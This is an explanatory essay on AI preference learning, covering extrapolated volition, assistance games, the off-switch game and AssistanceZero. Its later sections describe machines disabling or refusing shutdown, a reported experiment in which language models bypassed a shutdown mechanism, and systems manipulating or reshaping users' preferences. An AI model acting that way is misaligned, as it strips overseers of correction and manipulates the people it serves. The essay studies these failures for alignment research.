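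### Whether the details matter

Each step requires choices that Nadia's mind doesn't determine. In the toy model, the robot dislikes seeing an egg move to the right along a conveyor belt, but has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor. The default rule in such cases gives both groups the same average score. Suppose the belt has four squares, each square scores 1 point less than the one to its left, and an egg on the floor scores 0. The squares then score 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, which ranks an egg on the first square above an egg on the floor, a preference the robot never had. If the designers had instead scored the first square 0, the others would score −1, −2 and −3, and no square would rank above the floor.

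Armstrong thinks his rule produces odd values. In his example, the robot's meta-preference for ignoring everything except the bins removes these values. A person might have no such meta-preference, or might never discover the odd values.

He hopes that such choices won't matter much, because the procedure includes very general preferences, such as not killing everyone, that push the result away from disaster. A rough approximation might then be good enough. He imagines a machine that abolishes all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. People can easily see that nobody's preferences, taken together, would favour total loneliness. A very intelligent AI working out the procedure's result would see this too, even if it couldn't calculate the rest.

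One reader questioned this argument because the procedure seemed separate from the AI, in which case the AI's intelligence couldn't improve the result. Armstrong replied that the AI would have the ideal procedure as its target and use its intelligence to approximate it. This makes the argument coherent, but it works only if the designers get the AI to aim at the ideal result and that result is a good one. The procedure also protects people best against outcomes they can already recognise as terrible.

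*Some Comments* suggests that Armstrong's plan as a whole may have too many parts designed by hand. It compares the plan to image recognition, where researchers spent years building systems from parts that people could understand, then did better with large models that had almost no such parts. The post especially criticizes relying on people's views about how to combine preferences, since people often express views that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them.

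People might also reject the result. If a machine told Nadia what she really prefers, she might answer that no machine can tell her that. Armstrong suggests involving her in the construction so that she is more willing to accept the result. He also suggests that the AI could subtly manipulate her towards it if everyone were confident that it was safe. A reader replied that if people found out, they would trust the AI less and rebel more. Manipulating Nadia would also remove a useful safeguard, because her refusal could be the first sign that the procedure had gone wrong.

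### What a better-informed person would want

Armstrong's procedure mostly records the judgements Nadia would make now. The alternative is to improve the person before asking. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), Loeb gives simple cases that make this attractive. A thirsty person stops wanting the liquid in a glass when he learns that it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged stops wanting it when he learns that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. In each case, the later desire seems better because it is better informed.

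The economist John Harsanyi held that a person's true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and was in a state of mind suited to rational choice. The philosopher Peter Railton asked instead what a fully informed version of that person would want her actual self to want in her actual position. The difference matters if Nadia doesn't know whether the hospital in the city has a night bus. A fully informed Nadia would have no use for a timetable herself, but would want the actual Nadia to look at one.

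Norlin (1995), reviewing a critique of these theories, describes this informed version as an "Ideal Advisor" who understands, intellectually and imaginatively, the different lives the person could lead. Most such theories are about what is good for her, which is narrower than what she wants. To cover preference in the sense used here, the advisor would also have to report what she wants for her daughter, her patients and the world.

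The philosopher David Sobel argued that no adviser could comprehend all of these lives from the inside. Part of what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community is not knowing any other way to live. An adviser who remembers other lives can't have that experience, and if she forgets them while she has it, she can't compare the lives at the time.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers choices between a religious and a secular life, or between a life in business and one in the arts. We would become different people depending on how we chose, and each would come to value some of the activities in her own life. Nadia may come to care more about her career if she moves to the city, or more about her neighbours if she stays. An adviser who knows both facts still doesn't know whose point of view to use when comparing the two lives.

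Rosati also asks why the adviser's opinion should matter to the person she advises. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati objects that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives, even though her ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are also part of her motives. Nadia's wish to care less about status would then help shape her informed self, just as it changes the weights in Armstrong's procedure. This reply makes the adviser more like the person she advises, but somebody still has to decide how strongly an ideal counts against the motives it opposes.

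### Extrapolating one person's volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed giving an AI a goal of this kind. His proposal concerns humankind, but he introduces it with one person, Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box *A*, but the diamond is in box *B*. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is for box *B*, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

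Besides more knowledge, the extrapolated Fred has more time and ability to think. If Fred now plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, he might find a much simpler method after another week's thought. The extrapolated Fred is also closer to the person Fred wishes he were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to stop Steve from hurting people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes can never justify killing. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his decision, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

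Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. He would accept box *B* immediately, but he might find the wishes of a vastly more intelligent Fred incomprehensible.

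As distance and spread increase, positive advice should lose force faster than warnings. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes.

Yudkowsky describes what the extrapolation should achieve, but gives no exact procedure for it. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define such a goal precisely. Indirect normativity means specifying a goal by the process that would determine it, without stating the goal directly. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises the proposal, the designers make a mathematical model of one person's brain, then specify an environment in which the modelled brain would spend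 centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's utility function is whatever the modelled brain settles on.

This definition is exact even if nobody can work out the result, like the computer program in Nesov's comparison. Mathematicians can estimate how many primes lie below 2^(2^100) without counting them, and the hope is that an AI could similarly estimate the outcome of the reflection. Christiano didn't consider his proposal an adequate solution, but he claimed it was the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

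Later discussions raised two problems. An AI might become able to gain power before it could reason well about such an abstract definition. And the imagined person would decide in conditions unlike any real people have lived in, so it is hard to know whether centuries alone in an artificial environment would make her wise or mad.

### Choosing the ideal version

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that idealisation is difficult because people's values, beliefs and habits of thought are tangled together, so nobody can hold the values fixed while improving the rest. If Nadia's brain instead stored a utility function in one place, a machine could give her more knowledge without changing it.

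He gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If full information includes having read the novel, her ideal self is an egoist. Before reading it, she would say the book brainwashes people, but afterwards she would say it had shown her a better way to live. In a more extreme example, Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with patterns of light for reasons he can't understand, and thinks his own choice of happy puppies is a terrible mistake.

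Carlsmith looks for a way to choose the right process of idealisation. Giving someone all the facts would stop her from drinking poison by mistake, but it wouldn't settle a conflict between things she wants for their own sake. If she chose the process herself, she might be torn about that too, and her choice would be beyond criticism. Letting her ideal self choose is circular, and a process that brainwashed her into wanting only paperclips would also leave her approving of that process.

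One reader of the essay proposed "little baby steps". Nadia could first choose a modest improvement, such as a good night's sleep and a quiet month to think. The improved Nadia would choose the next step, and so on. Carlsmith thought this approach was reasonable, and Nadia has much better grounds to trust a rested version of herself than a galaxy-sized one. But the reader admitted that even early steps involve value judgements, since they can change the balance between conflicting desires.

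The ideal versions may also agree on a lot. Carlsmith doubts that many of his ideal versions would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can treat these as mistakes without deciding which version has authority. Where the versions disagree, he thinks a person can listen to them as advisers but ultimately has to choose what to value. On this view, part of the ordering doesn't exist until she chooses it.

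### When the order of reflection changes the result

The ideal versions could disagree even if they had all heard the same arguments, because they might have heard them in a different order. MacIver (2014) gives a harmless example with a logic puzzle. Someone can take $100, or take $200 if a proposed solution to the puzzle is correct. He finds that it works and takes the $200. He is then offered $100, or $200 if the puzzle has any solution. Having just seen one, he again takes the $200. If the second choice had come first, searching for a solution might have taken too long to be worthwhile, and he could sensibly have taken the $100. Unlimited time to think would remove this difference, since he wants the same thing in both cases.

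Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong, was concerned about arguments that change what people want. He said he didn't know what many of his preferences should be, and that he saw no way to find out except by seeking out and listening to arguments.

The order in which Nadia hears arguments could change what she chooses. Suppose she gives ambition a weight of 3 and friendship a weight of 2. One argument convinces her that ambition is admirable and moves its weight halfway from its current value to 4. Another convinces her that ambition is vain and moves the weight halfway to 0. If she hears the argument for ambition first, the weight goes to 3.5 and then to 1.75, which is below friendship's 2, so she sees her friends. If she hears the argument against it first, the weight goes to 1.5 and then to 2.75, so she works.

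Repeating the arguments doesn't help if they keep having the same effect. The weight ends up alternating between about 1.3 after she hears the argument against ambition and 2.7 after she hears the argument for it. The order would stop mattering if she counted her starting weight and each argument equally, since the average of 3, 4 and 0 is about 2.3 in any order. But then whoever chose this way of averaging has decided that she should go to work.

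Nesov replied to Wei Dai that arguments should help people discover what their fixed preference implies and should not modify it, much as a proof settles a mathematical question without changing it. He accepted that people respond to arguments irrationally, so listening to an argument risks replacing their original preference with a different one. But if they refused to listen, they would learn less about what they want. Nesov's reply describes what a good argument would do for Nadia, but not which of the two arguments about ambition is the good one.

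### What each approach has to assume

Both approaches need normative assumptions, though in different places:

| | Combining current preferences | Extrapolating to an ideal version |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as her preference | Judgements she would make this week, after weighing | Judgements she would make after improvement |
| What the machine must know | Her mental models, their weights and what they refer to | How she would change over a long period |
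| What designers must decide | How to extend, compare and add the judgements | Which changes are improvements and when to stop |
| Main risk | Keeping her faults and filling gaps arbitrarily | Serving a person whose values she would reject |

Armstrong deliberately keeps the result close to Nadia's current values, because he thinks that someone who reflects for a very long time may drift to values that have little to do with those she started with. The drawback is that the machine relies on her reactions to situations she has barely considered. If she has never thought about whether simulated people can suffer, a week of one-step hypotheticals will collect her first impressions, however carefully the machine then combines them.

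Extrapolation gives her time to think about such questions, and a defender of indirect normativity would let her deliberate until her conclusions had probably stopped changing. But stability isn't enough, because she would also stop changing her mind if she became a dogmatist. The approach therefore assumes that she has reason to accept the changes along the way, which gets harder to check by asking her as those changes take her further from her current views.

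The two approaches can give similar advice when the changes are modest. If Nadia has a strong meta-preference for relying on what she would think after a month's reflection, Armstrong's procedure can give those judgements more weight, and a cautious extrapolation might stop at about the same point. The advice would differ if the month changed her in a way she now dislikes, such as by making her indifferent to her old friends. An extrapolation that treated the month as an improvement would then favour working this evening, while Armstrong's procedure would still count her friendship at its present weight and favour seeing her friends.

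## Acting while the preference is still uncertain

Nadia's free evening would end long before a machine could work out what she would want after a month's reflection. To help her, the machine has to act on an incomplete and possibly mistaken idea of her preference. What it should do depends on how much it can still learn from her and how reliable her answers are.

### A game with one shared reward

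Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a game between two players on the same side. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. At each step, a person and a machine both see the current state *s*. She takes an action *a*ₕ, the machine takes an action *a*ₘ, and both earn the same reward:

*r*(*s*, *a*ₕ, *a*ₘ; *θ*)

Here *θ* stands for whatever about her wants determines the reward. She knows *θ*, but the machine starts with only a probability for each possible *θ*, never sees the reward, and has to learn from what she does.

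In an assistance game, a machine helping a person who wants coffee every morning tries to get coffee for her, whereas a machine that adopted her reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself. The game also gives her a reason to teach the machine, which can mean making coffee less efficiently than she could, for example by stopping to show it where she keeps the spare beans.

In an example from the paper, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The machine then makes either 90 of one or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth *θ* to her and a staple 1 − *θ*. Suppose *θ* is 0.52, and the machine initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The machine infers that *θ* is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of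 each, her two items are worth 0.04 less, but the machine infers that she values paperclips and staples about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

The person has a reason to teach, and the machine has a reason to learn and ask questions, because all three raise the shared reward. Nobody has to instruct the person to teach or the machine to learn.

A machine that only watches a person can remain unsure what she wants. Suppose it thinks Nadia is equally likely to want coffee in particular or to be just as happy with tea, and it sees her take coffee. Someone who wants coffee always takes it, and someone who is happy with either takes it half the time, so the probability that she wants coffee in particular rises only to two thirds. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that this kind of limit remains even if the person never makes a mistake. Nadia could get past it by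 choosing an action partly to inform the machine, such as pushing the tea away, provided the machine interprets it that way. The paper studies this kind of teaching and identifies conditions under which it leads to the best solution of the whole game.

### When to let the person decide

The household robot that found an unopened packet of cigarettes on Nadia's table is considering throwing it away. With invented numbers, there is a 0.6 probability that this is worth +10 to her and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10. Leaving the packet alone is worth 0. The robot can also tell her its plan and let her allow it or stop it:

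| What the robot does | If the plan is good for her | If the plan is bad for her | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the packet away at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lets her decide, and she always judges rightly | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Lets her decide, and she errs with probability *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −10*e* | 6 − 10*e* |

The last figure is 0.6 × 10(1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10*e*, which simplifies to 6 − 10*e*. Letting her decide beats acting at once only when this is more than 2, so *e* must be below 0.4. If the time and annoyance of being asked take away 1 point, the limit falls to 0.3.

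*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same reasoning to explain why a machine might let a person switch it off. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while she decides whether to press the switch. The paper proves that if she always judges rightly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is better whenever the machine thinks the plan could be either good or bad for her.

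Nadia's decision has to depend on whether the plan is good. If lightning had a 50% chance of disabling the robot while it waited, regardless of whether the plan was good, waiting would be worth 1, compared with 2 for acting at once. The robot would therefore have a reason to protect itself from lightning but not from Nadia.

The more confident the robot is, the more reliable a person must be for it to defer to them. With equal stakes on both sides, it defers only to someone who is less likely to be wrong than it is, so at 95% confidence it would overrule anyone who errs more than 5% of the time. Overruling a person can be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child shouldn't have an off switch.

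The argument for deferring is therefore weaker when people know their own preferences less well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who makes Boltzmann errors, which become rarer as the stakes rise. With a *β* of 0.1, Nadia would err 27% of the time when 10 points are at stake and 48% of the time when 1 point is. The robot would consult her about the 10-point decision but not the 1-point decision.

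Real people may not follow this pattern, since most have never compared the whole lives that a powerful machine might arrange for them. If people are worst at judging the largest questions, the machine has the least reason to consult them when a mistake would do the most harm.

When a person is forced to choose between options she can't rank, her choices can look like errors. A machine that treated them as poor judgement could stop consulting her about the conflicts that only she can settle. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when a person's rationality is limited, the machine will stay under her supervision only if it tracks its uncertainty about what she wants, rather than relying on a single best guess.

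Designers could make a machine less confident than its evidence justifies, so that it asks more often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this reduces the good it can do, especially when it has many actions to choose from. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that when a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that infers and serves her preferences can always do better than one that follows her literal orders. But they also studied how much worse the robot does when it is wrong about what she cares about or how rational she is, and suggested that robots err on the side of obedience.

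### A machine with nothing left to learn

If Nadia errs 10% of the time, letting her decide about the packet is worth 5. If the robot could instead disable its off switch, watch her for a month, and find out for certain whether she wants the packet gone, acting on that knowledge would be worth 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their result doesn't cover this case. In their game, the person's decision is the only source of information. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

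Nadia would lose little by this if the robot learned her true preference. The danger is that the robot learns all it can and is still wrong. Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of fully updated deference. The robot defers only because it expects to learn something, so it has no reason to defer once it has nothing left to learn.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that believes people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer lunges for the off switch, which is strong evidence against blue paperclips. If the AI guessed between the other two, it would have a 50% chance of being right. Letting people switch it off and pursue what they want themselves is better than guessing if they would achieve more than half of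 what the AI could achieve if it knew the answer. But the AI does better still if it refuses to shut down, finds out whether people want red paperclips or yellow staples, and then makes as many as it can. People actually want neither, but the AI never considers that possibility, so no amount of evidence will lead it to what they want.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes scenarios in which programmers' errors in the possible reward functions have a similar effect. A shutdown command influences the machine only by giving it information about which actions are valuable. If every reward function it considers favours throwing the packet away, Nadia's command to stop gives it no useful information. Carey argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified component works correctly, but he finds difficulties with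 simple ways of doing this.

Keeping the machine uncertain forever doesn't solve the problem. If no evidence could change its probabilities, it would do whatever scored best on average across its hypotheses, as if it had a single fixed utility function.

Defenders of assistance games reply that the paperclip example leaves the truth out of the machine's hypotheses. If the machine gives some probability to what people really want and interprets the evidence correctly, it will resist shutdown only when shutdown would be worse for them. The fault would lie in its starting assumptions rather than in the use of uncertainty. This is correct, but people want an off switch largely as protection against faulty starting assumptions. Some of those assumptions concern what counts as a mistake, and no behaviour could correct them. If the robot assumes that Nadia secretly wants to smoke and objects only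 out of guilt, her objections will never persuade it otherwise.

Stuart Russell, who helped develop assistance games, also debated the objection with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's side argued that designers who can't specify human values directly would instead have to specify a method for learning them correctly on the first try. Russell compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Nobody could guess the answer, but someone can write a procedure for finding it and prove that the procedure works. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct learning method is probably much simpler than a full description of what people want. But if the method learns the wrong thing, he said, the machine will pursue it just as persistently as if someone had programmed it in. Russell maintained that the machine would still let people switch it off, because it starts with weak assumptions and converges on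 an answer only gradually.

The most practical reply is that a machine may be far from having learned all it can. Until then it gains by asking, and researchers can use the time to improve their models of human error. Uncertainty is therefore useful as temporary protection, but nobody knows how long that protection would last. A machine with enough foresight might also avoid shutdown early on because it expects to do better after learning more.

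### Building houses without seeing the plan

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in very small settings. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made the calculation exponentially easier and removed the need to assume that the person is rational. In the larger problems this made solvable, the person used her actions to teach the machine her goal, and the machine interpreted them as teaching. Even so, most experiments involved about ten possible goals or fewer.

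Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, moved to a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the person knows what the finished house should look like. Both gain a point when either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point when either does so incorrectly.

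PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, did badly. The assistant's early guesses were usually wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the assistant might then stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

The method AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant then searches possible sequences of actions, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess and Go. In tests with a simulated builder, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO.

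The assistant also needs a realistic human model to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models. Models that assumed people choose nearly optimally predicted their actions poorly and built too fast. Models that only imitated people predicted them well but built too slowly. A combination of imitation and planning came closest to real behaviour overall, and the researchers used it to compare AssistanceZero with two more conventional assistants:

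| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the simulated builder placed or removed | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts what the builder will do and does it | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In one study, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. They rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones.

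This is good evidence that a machine can learn a complicated goal while helping with it. But the game gives the person a definite, unchanging goal that she can see, so it avoids the hardest problems of learning preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, partly because it is hard to judge whether a single step, such as moving left, was helpful.

They suggest applying the method to chatbots by treating each message as an action. One language model would play a user with a task, and another would judge whether the chatbot had completed it by the end of the conversation. This would give the chatbot an incentive to ask clarifying questions and less incentive to fool the user, because the judge would be given the real task. But real users may not know what they want, whereas the simulated user starts with a written task.

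Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes bypassed a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which normally takes priority over what a user writes. The experiment didn't test models trained with assistance games, so it doesn't show whether such training would reduce this resistance.

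### When the learner changes what it measures

A machine that chooses when and how to ask what a person wants can influence the answer. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) considers agents that learn which values to adopt. If such an agent already prefers some outcomes, it may have a motive to steer its learning towards values that favour them.

Suppose a machine's score depends on how well it carries out whatever Nadia asks for. It can earn 10 points by buying her cigarettes, which is easy, or 4 by helping her stay off them, which is hard. She has an 80% chance of asking for cigarettes at the end of a night shift and a 20% chance on a day off; otherwise she asks for help staying off them. Asking her after the night shift earns an expected 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 points, and asking on the day off earns 5.2. The machine will therefore ask after the night shift, when she is tired.

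The machine would have no motive to time its question to make the easier task more likely if it treated her answer only as evidence about a preference that asking can't change. If it now thinks there is a 30% chance that she wants to smoke, the probabilities it might hold after her answer must average 30%, whenever it asks. It can't expect to shift that average by choosing when to ask, so it does best to ask when her answer will be most informative. But this assumes that she already has a preference. If she constructs one as she answers, when the machine asks partly determines what she wants.

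A machine can also change preferences that people already have, as false reports sometimes did in the choice-blindness experiments. The original assistance game doesn't allow for this, because it treats *θ* as fixed. A machine that changed what Nadia wanted would treat her new preference as one she'd had all along.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a machine's actions can change a person's reward function. In one example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant aims to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling satisfied, which would have horrified her earlier self.

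In another example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first one −100, but once he has changed, he rates each later one +100. After three, the total is +100. A system that adds up the ratings he gives at each step will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person can change only once and can't change back. A system that maximizes the sum of the person's ratings will cause the change if their average rating would be higher afterward and the system plans far enough ahead. For instance, if changing Nadia subtracts 10 points from the total at first but then adds 0.01 points a day, the loss is made up after 1,000 days. Planning less far ahead removes this incentive but can create others. A system that considers only the next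 click has an incentive to show misleading headlines, because it ignores the trust it will lose later.

The numbers alone don't show whether influence is bad. Instead of conspiracy theories, they could describe a treatment that Nadia dreads at first and is glad of afterwards. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count, including these six:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
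|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The machine makes her easier to please |
| The person at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The machine holds her to wishes she has outgrown |
| The person she would have become without the machine | The machine can't help her improve on that, and may still influence her badly |
| One version of her that the designers choose | The designers may choose the wrong one |
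| Every version of her she could become | The machine may have to do nothing |

They compare recommender systems that learn from clicks to the first rule. They compare ordinary RLHF to the second because annotators judge an answer after reading it, so a chatbot can do well by flattering them or hiding information. Laidlaw and colleagues cite more recent research on the same danger.

A machine following the third rule can still change someone by serving their early wish, even though it gains nothing by changing a judgement it will never consult again. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A machine that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and keeps encouraging him after he has come to hate it.

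The last rule lets the machine influence a person only if every version of her would judge the result to be at least as good as what would happen if the machine did nothing. It would allow the machine to teach Nadia to cook if she would be glad of the lessons no matter how her tastes developed. It would forbid showing Bob conspiracy theories, but it would also forbid giving Nadia a treatment she would rather avoid now, even if she would later be grateful for it.

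Carroll and colleagues doubt that any rule can settle all these cases, but point out that people often help each other acceptably without one. A friend who helps Nadia stay off cigarettes is also trying to change what she will want next year. Nadia can argue with the friend, ask someone else's opinion or stop returning the friend's calls. A machine that helped her in this way would have to leave her the same options.
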